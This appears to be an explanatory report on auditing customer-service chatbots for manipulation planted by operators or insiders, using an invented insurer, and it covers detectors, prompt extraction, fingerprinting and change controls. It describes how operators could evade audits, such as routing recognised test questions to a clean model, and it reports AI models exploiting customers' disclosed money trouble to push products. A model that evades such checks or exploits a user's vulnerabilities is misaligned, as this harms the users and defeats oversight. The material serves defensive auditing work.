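The reviewer should list every account that can open or export logged conversations, including accounts at the supplier and the model developer, and ask what each one is for. Anyone who can both edit the prompt and read the logs can elicit sensitive information without help, so Calder should separate those permissions where it can. It also needs a record of who opened which conversation, stored where the administrators can't alter it. To test the record, the reviewer can add a conversation with an invented member, have a colleague open it, and check whether the record shows that they did.

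The permission check needs two test accounts, one with broad access and one with very little:

1. List the account that each of the assistant's tools uses. For Copilot Studio, Maester provides an automated test that finds tools using the maker's credentials, and recommends switching them to the user's own.
2. Create a harmless file with a distinctive invented fact that only the broad account can open. Ask the assistant about it from the limited account, both directly and through a general request for a summary.
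3. From the limited account, place a harmless instruction in a record, such as a request to add a particular word to the reply. Ask about the record from the broad account and see whether the assistant obeys.
4. Ask the assistant to write to someone who should receive only part of a file, and check what it includes.

If the invented fact appears in step 2, the reviewer should correct the permissions before changing the prompt. An added instruction to keep the file confidential might make the assistant pass a repeat of the test, but the assistant would still be able to open the file.

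## Detecting manipulation without access to the system prompt

A reviewer inside Calder can delete a line from the system prompt and see what changes. An outside auditor can't, but if Calder's managers ordered the line themselves, the auditor may be the only one willing to investigate. The auditor has to work from conversations, and perhaps from questions it sends to the assistant.

Jiang and colleagues name three possible auditors in this position. A company that hosts chatbots for many businesses could check them, customers could install a browser extension that checks them, and a consumer-protection agency could read the transcripts that people send with their complaints. A researcher who opens an account and asks questions would be a fourth. The table gives a judgement of what each can see.

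| Auditor | What it sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Conversations with many operators' assistants | The operators are its customers |
| Browser extension | Conversations of people who installed it | Those people may not be typical users |
| Consumer-protection body | Transcripts attached to complaints | Someone has to become suspicious first |
| Researcher with an account | Replies to questions of the researcher's choice | Invented members may not resemble real ones |

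### Three questions about a reply

Suppose the airline's assistant advises a customer who is short of money to take the voucher. An auditor who has the transcript can ask three questions in order:

1. Does the reply push an option?
2. Does it exploit something the user disclosed?
3. Does the push come from the operator?

A yes to the first question doesn't show wrongdoing, since companies may promote their products. Even if the answer to the second is also yes, that doesn't implicate the airline, because models sometimes use a customer's situation to push an option when the prompt gives them no goal.

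Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to answer these questions from the conversation alone. One detector screens all replies for pushes that exploit a disclosure, which combines the first two questions. Another separates exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk among replies that push an option. A third predicts, for the same kind of reply, whether the operator had given the assistant a goal.

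The training data consisted of replies from the nine open-weight models when the prompt stated the goal overtly. The screening detector was trained on 17,774 replies, the exploitation detector on 5,252 and the attribution detector on 19,334. An auditor could produce such data on its own computers, but wouldn't know which model or wording a real operator uses. The researchers therefore tested the detectors on new scenarios, on all four kinds of goal prompt, and on six closed models absent from the training data.

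The table shows how often each method correctly separated exploitative pushes from others. Half the replies in each test set were exploitative, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) | Message and reply | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model (DeBERTa) | Reply | 79.3% |
| Word frequencies | Reply | 63.7% |
| Two commercial LLMs without special training | Message and reply | 61.5% and 61.6% |
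| Three smaller LLMs without special training | Message and reply | 51.8% to 53.2% |

An auditor who asks a chatbot whether a reply is manipulative will therefore do badly. The commercial LLMs scored at most 62%, and only on replies written under an overt goal. Two LLMs also supplied the labels that counted as correct, but they were given the operator's goal, which the auditor's judge lacks, and they checked each sentence for use of the customer's disclosure.

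The customer's message helps detection because the same sentence in a reply can be exploitative or harmless depending on what she said. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the disclosure in each message with its opposite and labelled the replies again. On the 4,226 pairs where this changed the label, a detector given only the reply performed at chance, while one given both the message and the reply reached 96.1% accuracy. Most of the swapped conversations sounded unnatural, but the second detector was still 93.7% accurate on the natural ones.

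The detectors perform worst for the most vulnerable users. When customers of the open-weight models said that money was tight, the detector that read both texts missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes, compared with 10.4% when they said money was not an issue, possibly because sympathetic and manipulative sentences both mention the customer's trouble. Jiang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging these conversations or having a person review them.

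### Why attribution fails when the goal is hidden

Accuracy depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for flagging a reply. Jiang and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

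Here s⁺ is the score of the positive case and s⁻ is the score of the negative case. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and a useless one has an AUROC of about 50%.

For example, suppose three pushes from an operator's goal scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two from the model alone scored 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each operator push with each model push gives six pairs. The operator push scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

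The table gives the AUROC of two detectors for attributing the closed models' pushes to an operator. One was trained only on overt goals, and the other on an equally large mixture of all four kinds of goal prompt.

| Goal prompt in the test | Trained on overt goals | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| "Approved policy" | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Incentive | 94.8% | 93.2% |
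| Hidden | 53.3% | 84.3% |

With the open-weight models, the detector trained on overt goals reached 61.2% on hidden ones. Two human annotators also struggled, correctly attributing 56% and 66% of 50 sampled pushes written under the hidden-goal prompt.

A detector trained on overt goals probably learns the language of selling. Word frequencies alone gave an AUROC of 84% to 87% on attribution overall, so the replies must contain such cues. An assistant told to sound neutral drops much of this language, and its attempts to influence the user then resemble those a model makes without a goal. Detection also depends on how the assistant hides the goal. The same detector reached 88.3% on replies written in the style of a caring friend, but 48.0% on replies that gave only plain facts.

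Hidden goals still leave traces that a detector can learn, and one trained on replies with hidden goals reached 95.5% on new replies of that kind. More varied training data helps only if some of the replies conceal their goal. In the open-weight models, training on a mixture of overt, policy and incentive replies gave only 59.5% on hidden goals, while replacing the policy and incentive replies with caring-friend and plain-facts ones gave 81.7%. An auditor should therefore generate training replies that hide a goal in several ways, although a real operator might use a different one.

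The exploitation detector's AUROC stayed at about 90% on replies where the goal was hidden. It fell to 73.0% on a kind of vulnerability absent from its training data, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on an equally small dataset that covered all four kinds. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a reply used a customer's money trouble against her without being able to show that the airline ordered it.

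### Why most flagged replies may be false alarms

Exploitative pushes are probably much rarer in real conversations than in a test set where they make up half the replies. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 replies are exploitative. Suppose also that a detector flags 83% of the exploitative ones (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 83% of the others (its specificity). It finds 83 of the 100 exploitative replies, but it also flags 17% of the other 9,900, which is 1,683. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are exploitative, is:

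83 / (83 + 1,683) = 4.7%

About 20 of every 21 flags are false alarms, and someone has to read 1,766 replies to find the 83.

Jiang and colleagues tested the screening detector more realistically, on all the open-weight models' replies with either no goal or an overt one. Exploitative pushes made up 9.1% of these replies. The better of the two detectors that read both texts had a precision of 65.4% and caught 67.1% of the exploitative pushes. Across all thresholds, the area under the precision-sensitivity curve was 67% to 69% for the two detectors, compared with 9.1% for random flagging.

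These figures imply that the better detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless replies. The table uses that rate to compare the better detector with the invented one at both levels of prevalence.

| Detector | Exploitative share | Correct flags per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 83% sensitivity and specificity | 1% | 83 | 1,683 | 4.7% |
| Invented, 83% sensitivity and specificity | 9.1% | 755 | 1,545 | 33% |
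| Jiang and colleagues' screening detector | 9.1% | 611 | 323 | 65% |
| The same detector, if its error rates hold | 1% | 67 | 352 | 16% |

The screening detector is more precise mainly because it raises fewer false alarms, but it misses a third of the exploitative pushes. Its precision would still fall to about 16% if only 1% of replies were exploitative. Even the sample's rate of 9.1% is high for a real service, since half the assistants in that sample had an explicit goal.

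An auditor can learn more by comparing whole services than by judging single replies. With the same error rates, the detector would flag about 355 of 10,000 replies from an operator whose assistant never exploits anyone, and about 419 of 10,000 from one whose assistant does so 1% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The comparison assumes that the false alarm rate is the same for both operators, which may not be true if one sells insurance and the other sells shoes. Comparing similar businesses, or the same operator at different dates, would be safer.

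Like the tests of models, these detectors can miss omissions, such as a reply that leaves out the appeal deadline. The auditor can find such omissions only by asking questions whose correct answers it already knows.

### Matched questions from different users

The auditor could also test a live service with paired messages like Jiang and colleagues', which differ by one sentence. For example, the auditor could ask Calder's assistant what to do after a refused claim, sometimes adding that money is tight and sometimes that it isn't. The auditor should start a new conversation for each question and alternate the two versions, so that an edit to the prompt halfway through the test affects both equally.

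The auditor must choose an outcome that shouldn't depend on the difference between the users. A member who is short of money may reasonably hear more about the cheapest plan, but both members need to know the appeal deadline. Sending the same messages to the model without Calder's prompt also helps, because the model may treat the two users differently even without that prompt. The figures below are invented.

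| | Deadline mentioned, money tight | Deadline mentioned, money not an issue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's assistant | 52% | 74% | 22 points |
| Same model without Calder's prompt | 78% | 81% | 3 points |

Calder's service widens the gap by 19 points. With 200 independent replies in each of the four groups, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 31 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

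If Calder's assistant mentioned the deadline to only 50% of each group, the gap between them would be zero, and only the comparison with the plain model would show the drop of about 30 points.

### Comparing a service with the plain model

To compare Calder's assistant with the plain model, the auditor has to know which model Calder uses and have access to it through the developer's API. Calder may name the wrong model, and the assistant's own answer is poor evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model its name is much less reliable when the system prompt gives it a false identity.

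They also tested whether text alone could reveal that a provider had substituted a cheaper model. Trained classifiers scored about 50% at distinguishing full models from compressed copies, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the texts worked for some larger models but failed when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed copy.

Log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each word, give stronger evidence, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs its own copy of the model for comparison. Some hardware can certify which software and weights are running, but a provider has to agree to install it and offer the certificates. In Cai and colleagues' test, the hardware reduced the model's throughput by less than 3% under heavy load.

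A newer method works from text and costs very little. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They asked each service to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models favour different options, so the pattern of choices can identify the model.

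The auditor asks each of five questions 1,000 times through a trusted connection to the model, usually the developer's own API, and stores the answers. It then asks the suspect service each question 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services behave identically. The method combines the p-values p₁ to p₅ as follows:

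T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives great weight to very small p-values, so one revealing question can make the combined p-value small even if the other four show nothing. If the five questions give p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their ordinary average is 0.44, but T is about 63.5 and the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other, and detected most substitutions reliably. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they calculated.

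The test is less useful for finding a hidden goal, because harmless changes can also trigger a mismatch. The researchers kept the model the same and altered only its prompt or settings. In some models, minor changes, including neutral system prompts, often triggered a mismatch. For every minor change to Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least 69% of audits showed no mismatch. Some larger changes went unnoticed in all 100 audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash, so a match doesn't rule out an altered configuration.

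The auditor also can't tell from a mismatch whether the cause is a hidden prompt, retrieval, a tool or a different model. Calder openly uses a system prompt and RAG, so the auditor should expect a mismatch even if Calder is honest. The result would tell the auditor more about a company that claims to provide the model with nothing added.

An operator could also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe providers that identify likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Calder's software could similarly remove the appeals line whenever someone asked the assistant to pick a colour 50 times. Questions about refused claims would be harder to recognise as a test if they were worded as members would word them and spread over several weeks.

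### Testing whether a published prompt is the one in use

If an operator publishes its system prompt, the auditor can run the same model with that text and compare the replies with those of the live service. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a suitable test called Prompt Detective. Levin and colleagues designed it to find out whether someone had used another company's prompt without permission. It has five steps:

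1. Write several questions on the subject of interest and collect the same number of replies to each from the live service and from the model with the published prompt.
2. Use an embedding model to turn every reply into a vector.
3. Average the vectors for each version and calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages.
4. For each question, shuffle the replies between the two versions at random and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
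5. Count how often the shuffled similarity is as low as the original one or lower. That share is the p-value.

If the prompts are the same, it shouldn't matter which version a reply came from, so the original similarity should look like the shuffled ones. An unusually low similarity suggests that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett adapted the test to look for political and religious steering. They compared replies before and after adding a slant to the prompt, and included pairs with no change as controls.

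| Added slant | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
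| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy results are the most relevant to hidden goals. Those prompts told the model not to mention its beliefs, and the questions were about politics in general. The test still detected nearly every change.

The 37 Grok detections all concern the same change, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of the prompt that xAI had published. They didn't test whether xAI's live service used the published prompt.

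A low p-value shows that the replies differ, but not that the difference matters. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt could trigger the test. An operator who corrects an outdated phone number in the live prompt but not in the published one might therefore appear deceptive. The auditor should read the replies to see what changed before accusing anyone.

A high p-value doesn't prove that the prompts match. The auditor may have collected too few replies, or asked about the wrong subject. Pham and Le's altered prompts compromise the answers to chosen questions and leave most others alone, so they could pass if the auditor asked none of the chosen questions.

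The test also assumes that only the prompt can differ between the service and the copy. Kröger and Barkett didn't test changes to retrieved documents, and a service that searches the web may answer differently from a copy that doesn't. For Grok on X, live search results could produce a mismatch even if xAI had published the full prompt. The auditor would have to give both versions the same passages, which usually requires the operator's help.

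Repeated tests produce false alarms, as line-by-line tests do. An auditor that checks an unchanged service every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, can expect two or three false alarms a year. It should therefore confirm any alarm with new replies.

### Extracted prompts as evidence

Users sometimes get a chatbot to disclose its system prompt, which could give an auditor the exact line they are looking for. In February 2025, a user posted a line about Musk and Trump from Grok's system prompt, and xAI confirmed it. In May, Grok again described its instructions, but xAI never confirmed that wording.

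Such texts mostly contain less dramatic material. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The main prompt was 6,973 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and included rules on when to help with security testing. A subordinate agent for exploring files was told not to change any. None of these instructions sets a goal directed against users.

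The researchers could compare the text extracted from that subordinate agent with one recovered from the software's installation package. The two had a similarity of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, and gave the same operating rules in different words. The comparison supports the content of the extracted text but not its exact wording, which matters if the dispute is over a single sentence.

Zheng and colleagues had no such check for most of the 41 commercial models they tested. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar texts, and by that standard they succeeded with all 41. Their success rate measures how consistently the models describe their instructions, but it is weak proof that the descriptions are accurate, because a model could have learned a standard description of its rules in training and repeat it whatever its prompt contains. In 26.8% of cases, the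 models misidentified the company that developed them.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) compared extracted texts with the known prompts. On a set of short prompts, its best-performing method produced an exact copy in 71.5% of cases with a Falcon model and 87.4% with a Llama model. Longer prompts were less likely to be reproduced exactly in the three open-weight models, and earlier methods often added text that wasn't in the prompt. These are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

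Their main measure of success was a similarity of at least 0.9, which an extracted prompt could reach even if its most important line were missing. If Calder's prompt had 60 lines and the extracted version left out only the one about appeals, the two would probably still be very similar. The extracted text may also leave out instructions that the chat software adds elsewhere in the context.

Failure to extract a system prompt isn't evidence that the prompt is harmless. In Das and colleagues' tests, adding an instruction to keep the prompt secret reduced the extraction success rate to zero for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple secrecy instruction reduced the quality of extraction by only 6% in four newer models. The two groups used different methods and measures, so their results don't show that prompts are easier to extract from newer models.

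An auditor can test an extracted line by comparing the live assistant with copies of the model run with and without that line. Suppose a member posts what looks like Calder's prompt, including the line that discourages appeals. The auditor runs the same model with the full text and again without that line, then asks both versions and the live assistant about refused claims. If the live assistant mentions the deadline in 48% of replies, the version with the full text in 51%, and the version without the line in 83%, the live assistant behaves as though the line were there. Another instruction with the same effect could explain those figures, so they are stronger evidence that Calder's assistant discourages appeals than that the posted wording is accurate. The auditor should test the live assistant before publicising the text, because Calder could remove the line as soon as it learned of the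 leak.

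## Reviewing prompts and documents and controlling changes to them

A reviewer who can read Calder's prompt doesn't have to infer its contents from the chatbot's replies, but still has to decide which lines work against members. Calder also has to control changes to the prompt after the review.

### Marking a prompt line by line

In July 2026, Lin and colleagues published AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), an audit that checks the instructions in system prompts on eight dimensions.

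| Dimension | Question about the instruction |
|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Does it let users know that they are talking to an AI system? |
| Truthfulness | Does it favour accurate answers and admitted uncertainty? |
| Privacy | Does it limit the collection and disclosure of personal data? |
| Action safety | Does it make the assistant check before it acts? |
| User agency | Does it leave decisions to users, without pressure or hidden steering? |
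| Unsafe requests | Does it make the assistant refuse harmful requests? |
| Harm prevention | Does it direct users in danger to suitable help? |
| Fairness | Does it avoid discrimination and political slant? |

Lin and colleagues base each dimension on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the standard is the user's interest rather than the operator's purpose.

The reviewer first splits the prompt into instructions, most of them single sentences. The reviewer then gives an instruction +1 on a dimension if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. An instruction can get marks on several dimensions. The reviewer doesn't mark instructions that the product couldn't work without, which Lin and colleagues call core logic. At Calder, an instruction to search the plan booklets before answering would be core logic.

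Under this exemption, if an airline says that its assistant exists to promote vouchers, a reviewer could treat the voucher line as core logic and skip it. Calder's reviewer should therefore mark every instruction that gives the assistant a goal, even if the product depends on it.

Lin and colleagues marked the prompts in three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 first went through each prompt once per dimension and proposed marks. It was told to treat the prompt as text to analyse, not as orders to follow. Six trained people then rejected weak proposals and added instructions the model had missed. In the last round, three experts kept a mark of −1 only if they all agreed, because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation.

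Requiring all the experts to agree makes more sense for a public ranking than for an internal review. If three experts judged independently and each had an 80% chance of recognising a harmful line, all three would flag it only 51% of the time, but at least one would flag it 99% of the time. Calder can test a line that worries only one reviewer, since a false alarm just means generating some extra test replies.

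### Results for 88 products

| Finding | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protective instruction | 87 | 98.9% |
| Protective instructions on all eight dimensions | 21 | 23.9% |
| At least one instruction against users' interests | 34 | 38.6% |

Lin and colleagues report reviewing 3,249 instructions, but their final data contain 2,420 marks on 1,818 instructions. They don't explain the difference, which may consist of proposals that people later rejected. Only 74 of the 2,420 marks (3%) are negative.

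The 38.6% doesn't measure how many companies manipulate their customers. The most common problem, found in 18.2% of products, concerned user agency. Lin and colleagues connect it with coding assistants and agents whose prompts tell them to carry out planned actions without asking first, which is different from giving them a hidden sales goal.

A total can also hide a harmful line. Lin and colleagues summarise a prompt's balance with this formula, in which P is the number of protective marks and N the number of problematic ones:

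(P − N) / (P + N) × 100%

If Calder's prompt had 38 protective marks and one negative mark for the line that discourages appeals, it would score 94.9%, even though the 38 protective marks would not help members whose claims were refused.

### Where the prompts came from

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked and published prompts. The collections' maintainers said they extract a prompt in several separate chats and check that the text stays the same. As with other extracted prompts, text that stays the same may still be inaccurate.

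Lin and colleagues also looked for the same product in the other collections. They found a match for 50 of the 88 prompts, but the texts overlapped by more than 70% in only 22 cases. They attribute the low overlaps to different dates and to differences in what the collectors saved, which is plausible. For example, one copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters and another, which includes the full tool descriptions, has 237,000. The other 38 prompts have no second copy in these collections to check them against, so readers have to trust the maintainers. Even two identical copies could have a single origin if one collector copied from another.

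The sample favours products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users know how to extract them. It includes 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants, but no assistant run by an insurer, bank or airline. The 37 chatbots have only 13 distinct names, apparently because the audit counts successive versions separately.

The 40% figure is not a valid estimate for companies like Calder, because the sample leaves out operators that keep their prompts secret, and a small company may write its prompt with less care than a large developer. The products with the worst balance all had prompts under 4 kilobytes, which is less than two pages of text.

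### Three instructions for Calder's assistant

The instructions below are invented, and the marks are a judgement based on AISPA's rules.

| Instruction | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell members that you are an AI system." | +1 on identity transparency | Members know what they are dealing with |
| "Don't mention appeal deadlines." | −1 on truthfulness and on user agency | Members lose a fact that they need for a decision |
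| "Suggest that members call an adviser before they appeal." | Disputed | The call may solve the problem or use up the time |

Calder's managers could defend the third instruction by saying an adviser can correct a billing error in minutes, while an appeal takes weeks. A consumer group could reply that the deadline approaches while the member waits for a call. Lin and colleagues set aside 29 instructions from 15 products as grey areas of this kind, including one that told a chatbot never to end or suggest ending a conversation.

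To settle the dispute, the reviewer needs to know how long members wait for an adviser, whether a call pauses the deadline, and how many callers then appeal in time. Arguing further about the wording won't settle it. Calder could also add the deadline to the suggestion, which would remove most of the objection.

A prompt line can cause harm even if no reviewer objects to it on reading. xAI, for example, partly blamed Grok's antisemitic replies on ordinary-looking instructions about tone. Reviewers should therefore also test lines that seem harmless.

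### Controls on changes

A review of a system prompt covers only the version in use on that date. Neumann and colleagues traced edits to Grok's published prompt over a week in July 2025. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on July 9, added a similar one on July 12, and made two more edits on July 15. An audit on July 10 would have missed the line added on July 12.

Calder should start by listing every account that can change the system prompt, the corpus, the retrieval settings, the choice of model or the text that the chat software adds to messages. The list should include the supplier's accounts and any that programs use. Removing unnecessary access stops employees from editing anything outside their job, as a claims employee could if they kept access to the prompt from an earlier post. It doesn't stop the product manager, who needs that access.

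Requiring a second person to approve each change stops a product manager or administrator who acts alone. The software has to enforce this requirement, because people can skip a rule that exists only on paper, as xAI said someone did in May 2025. The approver should see the exact change and the reason for it, and shouldn't report to the person who wrote the change. Retrieval settings need the same approval, or an administrator could still favour one clinic with a multiplier.

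Help articles may change too often for two people to read every edit. Calder could require a second approver for edits to articles on cover, appeals and prices, and check a random sample of the rest.

A version history may deter a dishonest employee from tampering, and it exposes one who does. Neumann and colleagues propose recording what changed, when, why and by whom, along with the expected effects, the approvals and a plan for undoing the change. Calder should keep the history where editors can't alter it, and include the index, the settings and the model version so that an investigator can rebuild the assistant as it was on a given day. A history of Calder's own files won't contain a line that the supplier adds later, so to find one, Calder needs copies of the requests as they reach the model developer.

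### Recording where documents come from

Each document in the corpus needs a record of who wrote it, where Calder got it, who approved it and when someone should check it again. The software should copy this record to each passage when it splits the document. Calder can then trace a false claim to its author and check that author's other documents, which makes the record most useful against contributors and employees who write articles. In the Northfield example, the record would show that all three passages came from the network that owns the clinic, and the assistant could tell the member so.

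A contributor can also sign its files electronically. If the hospital network signs its leaflet, Calder can tell whether an employee altered the text afterwards, and the network can't easily deny that it made the claim.

Knowing where a document came from doesn't establish that its contents are true, and a list of the documents in the corpus can't show which ones are missing. To catch an administrator who removes the inspection summary, Calder also has to log deletions and rejected documents.

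Reviewers also have to choose what to read. Suppose the corpus has 3,000 documents, and 150 of them supply 80% of the passages the assistant retrieves. A reviewer could read those 150 first, then every document on appeals and exclusions, including those the assistant rarely retrieves.

### Testing, alerts and rollback

Testing before release can catch an employee's prompt line that changes important answers, or a contributor's false article that reaches the model, but only if the tests cover the right questions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which the tests didn't cover them. Anthropic had added a line to its programming assistant's prompt to keep replies short. The line passed several weeks of internal tests and went live on April 16, 2026.

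Users were already complaining about the assistant because of two earlier changes. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. While investigating, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

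Anthropic was not trying to get the line past its own tests, but an insider who knows Calder's tests could write a line that affects only questions the tests don't include. The test questions should therefore come from someone who can't edit the prompt, and editors shouldn't see all of them.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to this prompt, and says it will release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. If Calder used a new prompt in 5% of conversations for three days, the prompt would reach 1,500 conversations instead of 30,000. But only about 30 of those would concern refused claims, so Calder could detect only a large effect. It would still need prepared questions about rare subjects.

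An automated check compares the prompt, settings and index in use with the approved versions, and alerts someone outside the editing team if they differ. It detects changes made by an employee who bypasses approval or an outsider with a stolen password. It also detects a line added by a supplier, provided that Calder checks the requests the model developer receives. At 10,000 conversations a day, an unapproved line would reach about 70 conversations if an alert led to a correction within 10 minutes, and 20,000 if the line remained over a weekend.

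Rollback restores the last approved versions of the prompts and documents together. It doesn't stop insiders from making harmful changes, but it ends the harm sooner once someone notices. Rollback needs a second approver too, because restoring old text can cause harm, as xAI said it did with Grok in July 2025.

Restoring the prompt doesn't help a member who has already missed a deadline. Calder should use its logs to find the conversations that used the altered prompt and contact the members involved. Anthropic reset its subscribers' usage limits after its three faults, but a lost appeal is harder to remedy.

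None of these controls stops an operator whose leadership approves the change. Calder's managers can appoint the approver and accept a failed test, and the new version will not trigger an alert because it is approved. The controls make such a change harder to hide, since more employees have to know about it and the version history could become evidence.

### Showing users the prompt

If Calder published its prompt, outsiders could check what its leadership had approved. In a 2026 survey of 109 English speakers by Neumann and colleagues, 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Lin and colleagues cite the survey as showing that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency. This overstates the result, because about a fifth of the participants gave a conditional answer. One of the conditions was advice on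 legal, medical or financial matters, which would cover many questions to Calder.

Participants most often wanted to see the complete prompt (27.0%), followed by a summary (22.8%). About 60% wanted the information at first use, and about 55% wanted it after an update.

Many of the same people accepted arguments against publication. Security risks were a valid concern for 72.5% of them, and misuse for 57%. They worried least about the company's legal liability and brand. The survey can't show how many of Calder's members would read a published prompt, because it recorded stated preferences and 44% of its participants used AI at least daily.

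Few companies publish their system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists two that did by July 2025: Anthropic, for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI, since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the prompts of their leading systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had released model weights, but not the prompts of the services they ran. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with "continuous industry-leading transparency" for publishing prompts and specifications of how its models should behave.

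These model developers publish the prompts of their own chatbots. Anthropic's publication doesn't cover the API, so if Calder rented a Claude model, Calder's members would learn nothing from Anthropic about the instructions Calder gave it.

### Security, trade secrets and confidential review

The objections to publishing a prompt are that it tells attackers which rules to get round and that competitors could copy work that took months. Lin and colleagues accept that both the security and trade-secret concerns partly justify secrecy, although the six collections on GitHub suggest that secrecy often fails against determined people.

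Neither objection applies to every line of a prompt. Learning that Calder's prompt discourages appeals wouldn't help an attacker break in or a rival build a better assistant. Calder could publish the assistant's goals, the products it favours and the subjects it avoids, and withhold its fraud checks and exact wording. Neumann and colleagues suggest a short guide to a prompt's priorities, with full details in the settings. But the operator would write the guide and could leave out a hidden goal.

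Lin and colleagues propose confidential review by a third party. Operators would submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. A prompt that met the standard could receive a public certificate, and if it failed, the operator would receive a report on what to change. The text would stay private, which largely addresses both objections.

However, the auditor would see only what the operator submitted, and the operator could edit the prompt the next day. A certificate should therefore identify the exact version of the prompt and lapse when that version changes. There should be a quick procedure for small corrections, such as a new phone number. The certificate should also cover retrieval settings and documents, which AISPA doesn't examine.

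This is a proposal, and outside checks of AI products are still uncommon. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of 30 AI agents came with no third-party testing data. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. An operator with a hidden goal would have little reason to agree to a review unless a law or contract required it.

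### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

Even Anthropic publishes only part of its system prompts. Its *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for current models, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. In April 2026, Willison noted that the published text also omits the descriptions of the model's tools. But Anthropic keeps several dated entries for some models, so readers can compare them.

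A published prompt can also omit messages that the model's developer adds, which the operator may never see. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although he hadn't supplied it. He inferred that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. If Calder rented such a model, it could publish its whole prompt in good faith and still leave out text that affected the answers.

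A published prompt can go out of date if staff have to copy each change by hand, as xAI's did in 2025. Asking the chatbot for its prompt is a poor way to check whether the published one is current. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, produced what looked like its prompt, Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* pointed out that it might have found the regular Grok 4's prompt through a web search. In that case, the text would match the published prompt whatever Grok 4 Heavy's own prompt contained. Statistical comparisons of replies are better evidence of a difference, but they can't identify its cause.

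### Signed logs

A signed log could give an auditor more direct evidence. It relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a text. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. Each entry in the log can include the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

H is the hash function, eₙ is the new entry, and ‖ joins the two texts. If someone alters entry 12 in a log of 50, the hashes from 12 to 50 all change. Someone who controls the log could recalculate them, so an outside party has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

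Calder could use such a log without publishing its prompt:

1. Before each release, Calder adds a long random number to the prompt, calculates the hash and sends it to the outside party. The random number prevents people from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess against the hash.
2. With each reply, the software signs a record that contains the hash of the prompt and separate hashes of the member's message and the retrieved passages. These need separate hashes because they change with every question.
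3. In an audit, Calder gives the auditor the prompt and the random number in confidence. The auditor recalculates the hash and compares it with the outside copy and the records attached to replies.

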